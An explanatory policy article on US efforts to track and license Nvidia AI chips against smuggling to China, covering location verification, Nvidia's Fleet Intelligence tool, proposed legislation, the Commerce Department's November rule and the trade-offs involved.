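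Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. It also cannot always tell Malaysia from Singapore, because parts of the two countries are less than 20 miles from each other.

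The method assumes that the private key never leaves the chip. If someone extracted the key, another machine near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. Voltgrid News mentions a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. A smuggler with fewer resources can keep the chip off the internet. Under a tracking rule, the chip would keep working, and the authorities would learn only that it had stopped answering.

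A chip's failure to report is still useful information if the maker knows which chips it has sold and expects all of them to report. Investigators could then ask a distributor why 2,000 chips had never come online. If only some customers have to enrol, investigators can't use the lack of a report to tell a missing chip from one whose owner never had to report.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that can do some of this. An Nvidia official quoted by TRT World said it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with servers that Nvidia runs. Installing the tool was optional for customers, and Tom's Hardware noted at the time that smugglers could choose not to install it.

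Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence mainly as a way to find overheated, faulty or idle chips. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends readings on power, temperature, errors and networking to Nvidia's cloud service. Once a day, or when the customer asks, the service can also use attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and to compare its firmware with Nvidia's record of the official version.

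NVIDIA's description of the tool does not mention measuring delay, so the account of how it estimates location comes from the official and the press. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, citing The Register, also describes signed readings that include network delay.

Nvidia says the program only reads data and makes no changes to the server, and it has published the source code so that customers can check. Fleet Intelligence therefore cannot stop a chip. It supports attestation only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia has to rely more on what the operator's computer reports. This limit seems to come from Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip, since the researchers' demonstration used H100s.

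Nvidia has gradually made the optional tool a requirement for some customers. In early November 2026, *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian report citing Bloomberg, described a new rule requiring cloud providers in South-East Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them better access to scarce chips. According to the report, the tool did not automatically send Nvidia the chips' coordinates, and it was unclear whether existing partners had to enrol.

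On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department can audit the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by Nvidia's count. No outsider has checked that figure, and a single very large cluster can contain that many chips. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date, list of models or total for the chips it has sold. Nvidia will also send people to check that chips are still where they should be, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* noted that it had disclosed no penalty for a customer who refuses.

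Jensen Huang was chief executive when Nvidia made this announcement. He had resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*.

The requirement applies to companies that have a continuing relationship with Nvidia and have a reason to comply because they want more chips. A shell company that intends to disappear after one delivery doesn't have that reason.

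### What Nvidia and its industry have said

Nvidia began arguing publicly against built-in controls on 5 August 2025, in a blog post published in English and Chinese. It wrote that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and that American policymakers should drop such ideas because they would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors (Taipei Times, 2025). The Austin car dealer case, in which one stolen password was enough to disable more than 100 cars, supports that argument against a stop command. But the proposals before Congress concerned location, and Transformer pointed out that measuring delay to locate a chip requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

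The wider industry argued instead that the technology was not ready. In July 2025 several trade bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full feasibility review before it legislated. In March 2026 the SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips as a physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine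 asked it to confirm his account.

Nvidia's conduct supports Foster's account, which would be weak evidence by itself because the conversation was unrecorded and he wants the bill to pass. Eighteen days after the interview appeared, the company made its tool compulsory for a whole class of customers. Other companies seem to have done something similar for longer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft.

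The SIA calls the technology untested and infeasible, and the first objection is harder to dismiss. Alphabet is tracking chips that it owns, and most operators enrolled in Fleet Intelligence up to November had joined by choice, so neither example shows how well the method works against an owner who is trying to cheat. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the trade bodies have set an impossible condition by opposing deployment until the technology has been proved at a global scale. A law could address this by starting with a limited number of countries or chip models and paying outsiders to try to cheat the system.

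Nvidia has also changed its account of how much smuggling there is. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. In October 2026 the company told MIT Technology Review that the amount smuggled was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae. CafeF carried reports on 3 December that Huang had acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China.

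### Foster's proposal for a licence to run

In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that his planned bill would check that chips were where their export licences allowed and prevent chips without a proper licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act took up only the first of these aims, so it would provide no way to switch off a diverted chip found in a Chinese data centre.

Foster plans to return to the second aim by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. He has not said who would issue the licences, how long they would last or whether the check would need a live connection.

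The length of the licence matters most. A licence that a chip checked only once, at installation, would be an activation key. It would stop a smuggler from using chips stolen before activation, but it would not stop an approved distributor from activating chips in Malaysia and then selling them to China. To disable those chips, the licence would have to expire, as in the designs for offline licensing, and the authority would have to learn of the sale before the next renewal, possibly through location verification. An expiring licence also solves the problem of chips that never report, because an owner who kept a chip offline to hide it would still need a new licence.

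Foster's party takes control of Congress in January 2027, and he told MIT Technology Review that support for verifying chips' locations had grown among his colleagues, though those who support verification may not support a lock. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two thirds of both chambers voted to override his veto.

### The Commerce Department's rule

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has extended its legal control over sold chips without adding anything to them. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that an interim rule of 16 November requires licences to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The rule also limits how much computing power a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council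 official, told ChinaTalk that the limit equalled about 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips, or 800 H100s.

The rule covers chips that a company already has. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an operator can need a licence if it starts using chips on its premises to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Location verification could not detect such a breach, because a chip in Malaysia that works for a Chinese customer is still in the place its export licence specifies. An operating licence would not reveal the breach either, but it could be used to punish the breach once somebody had discovered it.

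Little can be done about chips already delivered, as the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows. American authorities opened an inquiry in 2024 and later a criminal investigation, and by June 2025 Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list, according to a government statement in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The list kept it from buying more chips from Nvidia but did not affect those it already had.

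McGuire welcomed the rule but expected smugglers to move to countries it does not name. A tracking requirement on the chip would still apply in those countries. He also pointed out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can rent computing power in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

### China's questions and what happened to sales

In late July 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over American proposals to put tracking and positioning functions in exported chips, though Congress had not yet voted on any of them. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator wanted to know whether such features could serve as backdoors into secure systems, which Nvidia denied.

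The Chinese had some grounds for suspicion. Garattoni's *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência* recounts an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in shipments of servers with AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. They were separate devices, not functions of the chips, but that might do little to reassure a foreign buyer.

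At about the same time, the Chinese government sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. Garattoni, citing Bloomberg, writes that the advice applied especially to government systems and state-owned companies. By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to The Standard.

Questions about backdoors were only one possible reason for that fall. The United States had banned sales of the H20 in April 2025, and allowed them again in August only if Nvidia handed over 15 per cent of the revenue. China also wanted to build up its own chip makers, and suspicion of American chips was a convenient reason to steer orders to domestic firms. Eastland reported that Nvidia itself later stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to sell in China. Nobody has published figures that separate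 these causes.

China has kept up its opposition. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### New weaknesses

Nvidia's warning about hackers applies most strongly to a remote stop command. It applies less to expiring licences, because an attack on them would stop chips only gradually. An intruder could not stop chips that have only location verification.

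Tracking adds some risk. A service that collects the position and condition of 100,000 chips would interest a foreign intelligence agency, and the program on each server adds software that may have flaws. The licence managers on factory computers also had a harmless purpose, but they had flaws that could let attackers in. The best reply is that operators can read the source code of Nvidia's program, and chip fleets already send out much of the same data. Operators of secret or isolated data centres may not accept any outside connection, and would then have to rely on the audits that the act allows.

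### Lost sales

Foreign customers may prefer a chip that no American agency can track. Transformer reported that Nvidia fears a loss of trust would reduce its market share, and opponents of the bill say it could drive buyers to Chinese companies such as Huawei. If that happened on a large scale, the United States would lose sales and track a smaller share of the world's chips.

Supporters can answer that Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's, and that Nvidia has almost no data-centre sales left to lose in China, where customers have the most reason to object. Tracking could even allow some sales, because a government that can check where chips go has less reason to ban their export. The machine-tool industry made a similar bargain with Japan over relocation detectors. The costs above are small compared with the trade that tracking is meant to stop. In one case, American prosecutors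 accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of scheming to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

This reply is more convincing for tracking than for a licence. An honest cloud company loses little if the Commerce Department can confirm that its chips are in Johor. It would be much more hesitant to buy a chip that stops working when a licence renewal fails, and might pay more for a slower chip without that risk. Nvidia's new requirement will not settle the matter soon, because customers who have waited months for scarce chips are likely to accept almost any terms.

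### Abuse and dependence

Whoever holds the location data or the key could use it for purposes other than stopping smugglers. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia has not said whether the Commerce Department will receive location data outside its audits. An agency, or a competitor who stole the data, could see where a company was building up computing power. A law could limit this by letting officials see only which country a chip is in, which is usually all that export control requires.

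An operating licence would be far more tempting to misuse. A government in a trade dispute could refuse renewals to a country that had broken no rule about chips. Requiring signatures from several governments would guard against this, but the United States has little reason to agree, since export controls exist to give it the final decision. If Congress adopted Foster's plan as an export measure, the licensing authority would most likely be an American agency acting alone.

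Foreign buyers would then depend on that agency to keep using chips they had already paid for. They now depend on the United States for new chips, software and repairs, and the November rule changed what some of them may legally do with the chips they have. But a company in Malaysia could ignore that rule with its own government's support and keep its chips running, though it would get no more. If the chips needed a licence, the company could not keep them running after it expired.

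Longer licences would give a hospital network or a bank more time to move its work elsewhere if renewal were refused, but they would also give a smuggler's customer more time to finish training a model.
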